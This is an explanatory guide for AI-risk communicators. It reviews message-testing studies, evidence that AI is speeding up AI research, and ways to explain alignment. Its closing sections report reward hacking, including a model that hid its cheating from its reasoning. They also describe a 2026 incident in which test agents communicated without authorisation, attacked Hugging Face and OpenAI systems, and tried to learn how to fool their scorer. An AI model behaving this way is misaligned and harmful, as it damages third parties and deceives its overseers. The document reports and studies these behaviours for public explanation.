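|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
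| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

Each person adds one point to one message and takes one point from another, so the four scores always sum to zero. Some message has to come last, however good they all are. Even if 60 in 100 people would sign a petition after reading the jobs message alone, and 55 in 100 after reading the extinction message alone, extinction could still score −0.35, because respondents report only which message is weaker, not how much it moved them. The table would also look the same if none of the four messages moved anyone.

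A ranking like this is useful to someone who has room for only one message on a leaflet. It cannot show that extinction messages fail, and a message's rank depends on what else is on the list. Seismic's list, for example, did not include the environment, which came first in a later British trial.

Three messages are also too few to judge a theme reliably. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Without it, mental health averaged about zero. Clumsy wording could have lowered the existential risk theme's average just as easily. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophe that AI has not caused, beat both inequality and mental health, so the results don't fit a simple rule that present harms beat future ones.

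The survey was meant to find out which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but it recorded only their choices between messages. Seismic's own focus groups give reason to doubt that the winning theme would produce the most action. Participants cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

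### Dial tests

In a *dial test*, people turn a dial to show their reaction while they listen, so researchers can see which sentences persuade them or put them off. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, held in late July and mid-August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full extent of the July break-in at Hugging Face became public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. Most respondents had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like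 conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

Engagious recommends that speakers start with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy, then describe the break-in as an emerging problem. Future dangers come next, first from people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, then from AI itself. Speakers finish with specific government measures, including federal testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

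Some smaller findings are useful for writing a script. The claim that AI makes people dumber was unpersuasive because users didn't think it applied to them. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", and some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Liberals liked the rules, but some doubted that anyone would enforce them. Respondents in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want only those policies may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause human extinction, but those who want to ban superintelligence probably do.

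The evidence for the break-in's effect is suggestive at best. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or name a client, and it had no control group. For the August round, it also replaced the script's argument about people getting dumber with one about dehumanisation, and openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, as could a month of news about AI. People in a focus group also influence one another, so a few horrified participants can make a whole room look persuaded. Engagious already thought speakers should begin with present concerns, and it reports no test of the opposite order.

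### Compelling arguments that change few minds

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again.

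In the main poll, 65 per cent of people gave the same estimate both times, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. The average estimate, which was 24 per cent overall, rose by about 1.3 percentage points. That rise may be due to chance. About 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and if each had been equally likely to do either, a gap at least that wide would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

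One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, with the same heading as the others but only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. This is a problem for any test that asks people what they find compelling. MaxDiff, which makes people choose among messages, may separate good messages from bad ones better than a five-point rating does, but Seismic didn't include an irrelevant message among its 18 to check this.

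The first poll, of about 40 people, listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one participants lowered their estimates and seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose slightly on average, so it attributes the earlier fall to them. It did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, but the explanation is plausible, and one reader pointed out that the counterarguments had no replies beneath them. Outside a survey, people who hear a warning about AI will soon hear someone dismiss it, so a test that presents only one side probably makes the message look more persuasive than it is.

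The appeal to expert opinion did worst. One reader attributed this to the text, which gave 5 per cent as an example of the extinction risk that experts see. Many participants had started well above that, and someone who began at 24 per cent and trusted the experts would have lowered their estimate. With about 45 people per argument, the ranking is too uncertain to show that experts fail to persuade, so it is weak evidence against campaigns built on lists of eminent signatories. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, recalled that the arguments contained no concrete examples, which Engagious later found to be the most useful ingredient.

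Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a much larger effect. He gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four short texts on AI risk, and 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned. But he had no control group and, instead of measuring concern beforehand, asked people afterwards whether the text had affected it. He offered three answers for an increase and one for a decrease, and people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. AI Impacts, by contrast, asked people for a number twice, and most gave the same number both times. In Wilson's study, a story about gradually losing control of AI did best and the text on expert opinion came second, but the differences between the four texts were small enough that they could be due to chance.

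### Randomised experiments from 2026

The most relevant randomised experiment is by Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements. In March 2026 the lab had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These figures come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to talk about present harms. The same sample size and date appear in *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how*, a page from the message-testing service Safe to Say.

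The index gives its top item exactly 100, so it presumably scores the other harms relative to that item. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that only 14 per cent of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated preference, but the post does not report how many signers had read about each harm.

Extinction ranked last in both the trial and Seismic's research, but the results for jobs differed. Social Change Lab and Seismic tested different lists of harms in different countries, and Social Change Lab asked about action. Any of these could explain that difference, and Seismic's focus groups had already hinted at the last. A campaigner in Ohio therefore has reason to doubt that a British ranking will apply there, or that the theme people find most compelling will also get them to act.

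Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's request for money to run such experiments, says that the results should help AI safety campaigners but acknowledges that messages may not work outside a controlled setting. It lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders and says that the lab's founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. These environmental ties may matter to readers when the environment comes first in a test, although random assignment and a plan registered in advance leave less room for a researcher's preferences to affect the result.

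According to the LessWrong post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. This is a correlation, and angry people may already have been more willing to act. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign*, which reports research on 24,785 Change.org petitions, also suggests that even if people share a message angrily, it may bring in few signatures.

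The strongest reason to doubt message tests comes from research on persuasion in general. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade 14,779 people in conversation. The researchers measured attitudes as well as actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The models had sizable effects on what people did, but the researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Giving people information changed their attitudes, but there was no evidence that it changed their behaviour. If the same holds for messages about AI risk, a campaigner who picks the message that produces the most agreement will not necessarily get more signatures than one who picks at random.

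Supporters of AI test messages too. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by Teneo, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, describes a randomised survey of 2,004 British adults. Practical promises, such as shorter waiting times in the National Health Service, did better than dramatic visions of AI transforming society. Similarly, when Engagious played its groups a script in favour of AI, respondents did not believe the miraculous claims about health and the economy. People apparently discount enormous claims about AI, whether hopeful or frightening, so part of the trouble with extinction messages may be their scale.

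FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. The institute drew on interviews and survey experiments. It wants AI to reduce bias and empower marginalised communities, so its advice may be less suitable for someone trying to prevent extinction.

### The psychological case against extinction messages

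Trippenbach and colleagues also argue from psychology that extinction messages are bound to work poorly, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they are inferring this from research in other fields and have no direct experiments on AI.

The argument about death relies on *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they cope by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. In a well-known early experiment, Rosenblatt and colleagues (1989) asked some of 22 Arizona judges to write about their own deaths before setting bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those judges set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010)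 combined 277 experiments and found a fairly large average effect.

The theory's record is worse in replications. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) had 21 laboratories repeat a classic 1994 terror management experiment with 2,220 participants. They could not reproduce the result, with or without help from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned. The dispute isn't over, so campaigners shouldn't treat the theory as settled.

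Even if the theory is right, it does not clearly predict that extinction messages will fail. Under the theory, thinking about death makes people hold their existing beliefs more strongly, so a talk on extinction might make someone who already distrusts AI companies distrust them more. The classic experiments also measure opinions on unrelated subjects, such as how harshly to punish a stranger, so they provide little evidence about whether people believe a warning about a particular danger.

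The evidence for *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying, is much stronger. Something that doubles every four months is 64 times as large after two years, but a person who expects it to keep adding the amount it gained in the first four months will predict that it is only 7 times as large. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 148 over five years and asked what it would be five years later. The right answer was above 20,000, and about two-thirds of people guessed less than a tenth of it.

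This bias may well make it harder for people to see how quickly AI could improve. It is a weaker objection to extinction messages, because a speaker can warn that superintelligence might kill everyone without mentioning growth rates. People can also learn to correct for the bias. In the spring of 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran experiments on how Americans pictured the spread of the coronavirus, and found that people who got help with the arithmetic became more willing to support restrictions (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*).

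The argument about personal connection starts from a finding some distance from politics, that people remember words better after considering whether the words describe them. *The As-If Machine* (2026) shows how researchers could test the idea properly. According to its subtitle, personalised stories make distant policy risks feel close. In its experiment on science funding, the personal scenario was a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to grants for training specialists. One comparison group read a moving story about a girl whose cancer was cured, and another used the same AI writing tool for something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers measured support for science funding separately from how close the problem felt, because a danger can feel closer without changing people's views on policy. A version for AI could compare a story about the participant's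 own town after a loss of control over AI with an equally vivid story about someone else's town.

Studies of *fear appeals*, messages that try to change belief or behaviour by describing a threat, test more directly whether frightening people puts them off. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with about 27,000 people in all. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so about 61 per cent of the people who saw a frightening message would score above the midpoint of the comparison group. It identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Fear appeals worked better when they included an action people could take, and better for one-off actions than for habits.

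Other reviews suggest that advice about what to do matters even more. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that a strong threat changed behaviour most when people believed that they could take the recommended action and that it would work. A strong threat without that belief produced the most defensiveness. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) selected experiments more strictly and concluded that a threat changed behaviour only when people had that belief.

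Extinction messages have a weakness here. Most fear-appeal studies concern health, and a smoker who quits greatly reduces their own risk, but someone who emails a senator about superintelligence reduces the risk of extinction imperceptibly and has to trust that many others will write too. People may therefore turn away from these messages because they feel powerless, whatever their feelings about death. Communicators can address this by asking for one specific action and giving evidence that similar actions have worked before.

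### Present harms first, or extinction?

The case for leading with present harms is that people already care about their jobs and their children, and that politicians respond to issues that voters rank high. Trippenbach and colleagues add that laws against present harms could also help with catastrophic ones. A law requiring companies to test chatbots for danger to teenagers, for example, would create auditors, reporting duties and liability rules that later governments could apply to more powerful systems. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of a teenager, Molly Russell, drew attention to harmful content on Instagram, and the law that followed covered far more than the content she had seen.

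Some of the post's other evidence is weaker. It contrasts about 300 people at Pause AI's London march with more than 1,800 signatures on a Pennsylvania petition against a data centre. But signing takes far less effort than marching, and the petitioners were trying to stop a specific local project. The post also says Seismic found that public concern about loss of control had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, but in their own paper, Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60 per cent.

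The most serious objection to leading with present harms is that it is a bait and switch. A campaign might recruit a mother with a story about a chatbot and a child's suicide, then use her support to demand a halt to superintelligence research, which she has never heard of. She may feel that the campaign used her grief if she finds out. Even if she never does, she may stop supporting the campaign once her state bans companion chatbots for children. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves worry that a campaign could stall after such a shallow victory.

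The best reply is that campaigners deceive nobody if they really care about the first harm and are open about the second. Engagious' recommended script appears to pass this test, because listeners hear about the threat from AI itself before the speaker asks them to support anything. But Engagious also said it planned to use people's current concerns to gain credibility and then "harness that credibility" for catastrophic risks, which is uncomfortably close to deception. The strategy of Trippenbach and colleagues is more open to the charge, because the public could do everything it calls for without ever hearing about extinction.

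People who favor stating the extinction claim plainly argue first from honesty. A speaker who mainly fears that AI will kill everyone but spends an hour on deepfakes misleads the audience about what they believe. Soares, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), also argues that listeners take the danger more seriously when a speaker states it without embarrassment. His evidence is largely anecdotal, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a more systematic test, in which people at a Harvard event were asked to estimate the risk before and after he made the case there. Even according to the LessWrong post against extinction messages, three people at ControlAI used the risk to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians. Experiments reported in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future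 Catastrophes* suggest that such warnings do not distract people from present harms.

Speaking plainly about extinction also makes a better case for an international ban on superintelligence. A voter worried about jobs has good reason to support retraining or a tax on automation, but no particular reason to support a ban. Anyone who wants the ban will have to explain the risk of extinction at some point.

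The best objection is that people can accept the claim and still do nothing, as The Argument's poll suggested. Parliamentarians are a poor guide to whether ordinary people will act, since they can act on their beliefs by signing a statement or drafting a law. Fear-appeal research offers the most promising answer, which is to give ordinary people an action they can take and some reason to think it will help. The messages in the ranking tests were only a sentence or two long, which left little room for either.

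None of these tests varied the order of topics, which is what the two sides disagree about. Researchers could give people the same material with either present harms or extinction first, then ask everyone to sign the same real petition and count how many do. Asking them a month later what they had signed and why would show whether those who heard about present harms first had learned anything about extinction.

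## Explaining recursive self-improvement

Whether speakers open with jobs or with extinction, they will need to explain the claim that AI may soon do much of the work of improving itself, because few Americans seem to expect this.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have built. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) also counts cases in which people still do almost all the work, and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. By his definition, it has already begun. A speaker who is asked whether it has started does better to describe how much of the work AI now does than to answer yes or no.

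### The explanation in four steps

It helps to start with the ordinary work people do in AI research, because listeners who know AI from films may imagine a machine that rewrites itself overnight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists several jobs: designing a possible improvement, writing tests to judge it, building the software to try it at scale, catching bugs, and adding whatever works to the next model. A failure at any of these can hold up all the others.

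AI already does some of this work. Researchers at OpenAI used to bring failing experiments to other teams' office hours. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, got good at this troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. This is only an anecdote, but an audience can picture it more easily than a percentage. For firmer evidence, a speaker could use a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which an AI system tries to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had reached the top of the scale.

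A speaker has to say that better AI "may" do more of the work of AI research, because some of that work is hard to check. Anyone can quickly test whether a program runs, but it can take months to learn whether a research question was the right choice. At OpenAI, high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what the agents produce.

Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much each gain helps with the next one, and on what else is scarce. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: five to write the code, three to wait for experiments on a limited supply of chips, and two to decide what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks, which is less than twice as fast. Even instant coding would leave five weeks. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%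 of its own code* reports that as Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more of the company's code, human review became the bottleneck.

Experts disagree mainly about these last two steps. At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some saw automated AI research as a possible source of extreme risk, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of the software researchers already use. A speaker can present the first two steps as fact but should say that experts dispute the rest.

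### Three ways the doublings could go

To illustrate the dispute, suppose AI helps double an AI system's capability in 12 months. The table shows the month in which capability would reach each level if later doublings took less time, the same time or more time.

| Capability, compared with the start | Accelerating: each doubling takes half as long as the last | Steady: each doubling takes 12 months | Slowing: each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last |
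|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| 8 times | 21 | 36 | 57 |
| 16 times | 22.5 | 48 | 97.5 |
| 32 times | 23.25 | 60 | 158.25 |

In the accelerating series, the doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. Their total never passes 12 ÷ (1 − ½) = 24 months, however many we add, so in theory capability becomes infinite after two years. The steady series is ordinary exponential growth. In the slowing series, AI still helps, but the remaining problems get harder faster than AI's help improves.

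"AI is improving AI" is true of all three columns. A speaker who says only that and then talks about superintelligence lets the audience assume the first column without giving a reason for it. "AI has doubled the pace of progress" doesn't show which column applies either. If a 6-month doubling follows a 12-month one, nobody can tell until the next doubling whether progress will keep accelerating or has sped up only once, with every later doubling also taking 6 months.

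The accelerating series can't continue without limit in the real world. Its tenth doubling would take about 17 hours and its twentieth about a minute, while training a large model takes weeks or months and building a chip factory takes years. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the *generation time*. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks this is highly unlikely, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

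Capability could still grow very fast even if each trip round the loop had a minimum length. Suppose each trip produces one doubling and none can take less than three months. The doublings then take 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on. After five years capability would be about 65,000 times its starting level, compared with 32 times in the steady series. Most people will find that hard to believe, partly because of exponential growth bias, so a speaker should show the arithmetic.

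A speaker who uses this example should also admit that nobody knows how to measure a doubling of intelligence. Ord points out that researchers don't even agree on what to measure. The numbers illustrate how a feedback loop can behave and aren't a forecast.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure. The research group Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work, including the 26 per cent that Claude leads, was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large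 parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

Press reports exaggerated the claim. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* opens by saying Claude is "directing" more than a quarter of the work, although it mentions human supervision a paragraph later. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude "also" collaborates on about 90 per cent, which may lead readers to add the two figures. Anthropic is partly to blame for choosing the word "leads", which normally describes the person in charge. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, at least kept that word in quotation marks. An accurate sentence would be: "By Anthropic's count, Claude can do most of the task, with a person supervising, in about a quarter of the company's AI research and development."

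The jump from 1 to 26 per cent is also less dramatic than it looks, because a task counts in full at AL4 but not at all at AL3. A modest improvement across many tasks could therefore raise the total sharply.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

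The common misstatement here understates the claim. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* says the system does "menial tasks", perhaps because people expect that of interns, but few people would call several days of a skilled researcher's work menial. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which listeners may take to mean that each researcher now has three extra colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that the figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A speaker could say that OpenAI reports having AI that can do some research tasks lasting a few days, if a person defines them and often helps.

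### How much faster progress has become

These figures describe how much work AI does, and a company could give AI a lot of work without progressing any faster. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. Someone who heard only the public wording might have imagined a much smaller effect.

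The best newer evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR (2026) had much less evidence for its September check of Claude Opus 5.5, which tested the model on five tasks over ten working days.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the speed-up was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the processing power used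 to train models. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

Anthropic's August statement and METR's finding can both be right, because Anthropic was describing the effect of AI alone. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. The uncertainty is wide enough that the real figure could be above or below 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

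There are several reasons for caution. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. With further automation, the index could also understate future progress. The biggest problem is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly.

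The figure most likely to mislead comes from informal polls in which Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A careless speaker could turn this into "AI research is now 12 times faster". METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers with AI tools took 19 per cent longer over their tasks but believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but people may be no better now at estimating their own productivity. Even a real twelvefold gain in part of the work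 can speed up the whole by much less, as the ten-week project shows.

Some readers drew much bolder conclusions from METR's report. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks, though he acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong. METR had said that it saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but that its understanding of them had changed several times and it was not confident. A speaker who wants one sentence could say: "An outside group that saw Anthropic's private data thinks the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, but most of the evidence is secret."

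### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even a real doubling of the pace would not show which of the three series we are in. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question and defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues even if a company adds no more researchers or chips. This is a demanding condition, because AI companies have been adding both very quickly. METR, where Cunningham works, supported the research.

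In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than one. The first is the return on research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1. The second is how much research effort rises with each extra point of AI capability, which they measure on Epoch AI's index of test scores. The third is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5. The condition is therefore

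1 × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1,

so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

They estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them four times as productive, and a 9 per cent gain compounded over 16 points is roughly fourfold. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

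This calculation is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the real figure below 9 per cent. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the figure at the end of the period could be much higher than the average, which covers more than a year. The paper also came out seven weeks before METR's report. And the calculation leaves out the revenue that better AI brings in, which pays for more chips.

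According to a rough estimate from September 2026, AI's help with AI research was not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself, but was getting stronger. The headline "AI cannot improve itself, study finds" would seriously misstate this result. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress could take off in easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, well before it does in messier areas. This point rarely reaches the public, and a listener who hears "self-improving AI" probably imagines a system that gets better at everything at once.

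### Analogies

People usually compare self-improvement to compound interest, a nuclear chain reaction or evolution. Compound interest is the best place to start, because most adults know that interest earns interest, just as one improvement in AI can help to produce the next. But a fixed interest rate only produces the steady series. The bank would have to raise the rate as the balance grew to produce the accelerating series, and cut it to produce the slowing one. A speaker can ask the audience whether the rate goes up or down as the balance grows. The comparison still leaves out scarcity, since a saver doesn't have to find chips or run experiments to earn interest.

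A chain reaction is better for explaining why small differences matter. Each atom that splits can split others, and the reaction grows if each split causes more than one other on average and dies out if it causes fewer. The economists' model also has a threshold of one, but AI below it keeps improving more and more slowly, as in the slowing series, whereas a chain reaction stops. Above the threshold, a chain reaction with a constant multiplier grows no faster than exponentially. Many listeners will also think of a bomb and assume the outcome is certain, although nuclear reactors control the same process every day.

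Evolution is the weakest of the three. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin "accelerating their own evolution". The phrase conveys that each generation builds on the one before. But natural selection works on random variation and has no goal, while AI companies choose what to build, pay for it and can stop. Calling the process evolution makes it sound like something that is simply happening to us. It may also suggest that the machines want to survive, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

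Ord compares recursive self-improvement to a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, a less common comparison that deserves wider use. The speaker plays a sound, the microphone picks it up, and the sound comes out louder each time round. The comparison shows the loop, the delay on each trip and the limit, since no amplifier can get louder for ever. Moving the microphone away can also stop the howl, which reminds people that they can weaken a feedback loop. An important flaw is that the equipment doesn't get better at amplifying as the sound gets louder, whereas a better AI system may also be better at AI research.

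## Explaining alignment and existential risk

Fewer people would worry about faster AI progress if they could count on AI systems to do what their makers intend. Speakers can explain in a few minutes why the systems may not, and since July 2026 they have had a real case to cite. Explaining how this could lead to human extinction takes longer because it depends on several further claims that well-informed people dispute.

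### Why training can miss its target

Developers train an AI system by giving it a huge number of tasks, scoring its attempts, and using software to adjust it so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. The software developer Willison describes this, for tasks with checkable answers, as setting a goal and having the model take "any steps necessary" to achieve it. Nobody writes down the system's aims or can yet reliably identify them afterwards. Many listeners assume instead that programmers write the system's behaviour line by line, so that bad behaviour must come from a bug or from someone's orders.

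Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so the score usually measures something slightly different. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game from a decade earlier. The designers wanted the AI player to finish the race, but the score came from hitting targets along the course, so the player learned to hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

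The boat is a good first example because an audience can see at once what the designers wanted and what they measured. It's also harmless and slightly comic, so a speaker should follow it with something recent. During training, one OpenAI agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely.

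Someone will ask why developers don't simply penalise cheating. They do, and OpenAI reports that it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. But users often want a clever shortcut, so it is hard to distinguish good shortcuts from cheating during training. Developers also can't penalise cheating they don't notice. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model in 2025 for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often kept cheating without writing about it.

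An AI can learn the wrong goal even when its score rewards the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player on a game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the player often ran past it to the end. The score had correctly rewarded getting the coin, but nothing in training distinguished "get the coin" from "go to the end".

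A familiar comparison is a call centre that pays staff by the number of calls they finish, so some of them hang up on difficult customers. It shows in one sentence how a measure can differ from its purpose. Its flaw is that staff want the money, whereas "reward" in AI training is a number that the developers' software uses to adjust the system. Saying that the AI "wants reward" is an extra claim that may be false.

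### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in this test, separate from one another. It had not turned on all the safeguards it uses for customers.

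Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, although no human had told them to. They obtained some private data and passwords, and agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems. A lay audience needs little more detail than this.

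The agents' reasons are more useful for explaining alignment, and investigators could look for them in the reasoning these models write out as they work. In the first weeks, most people thought the agents had been after the answers to the test. Küsters's *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* stated this as fact, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* gave a similar account. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got them.

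OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and OpenAI concluded that the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their main message board. An agent that can't succeed honestly and rarely gives up has few options except cheating. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It says training reinforced this behaviour, which "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

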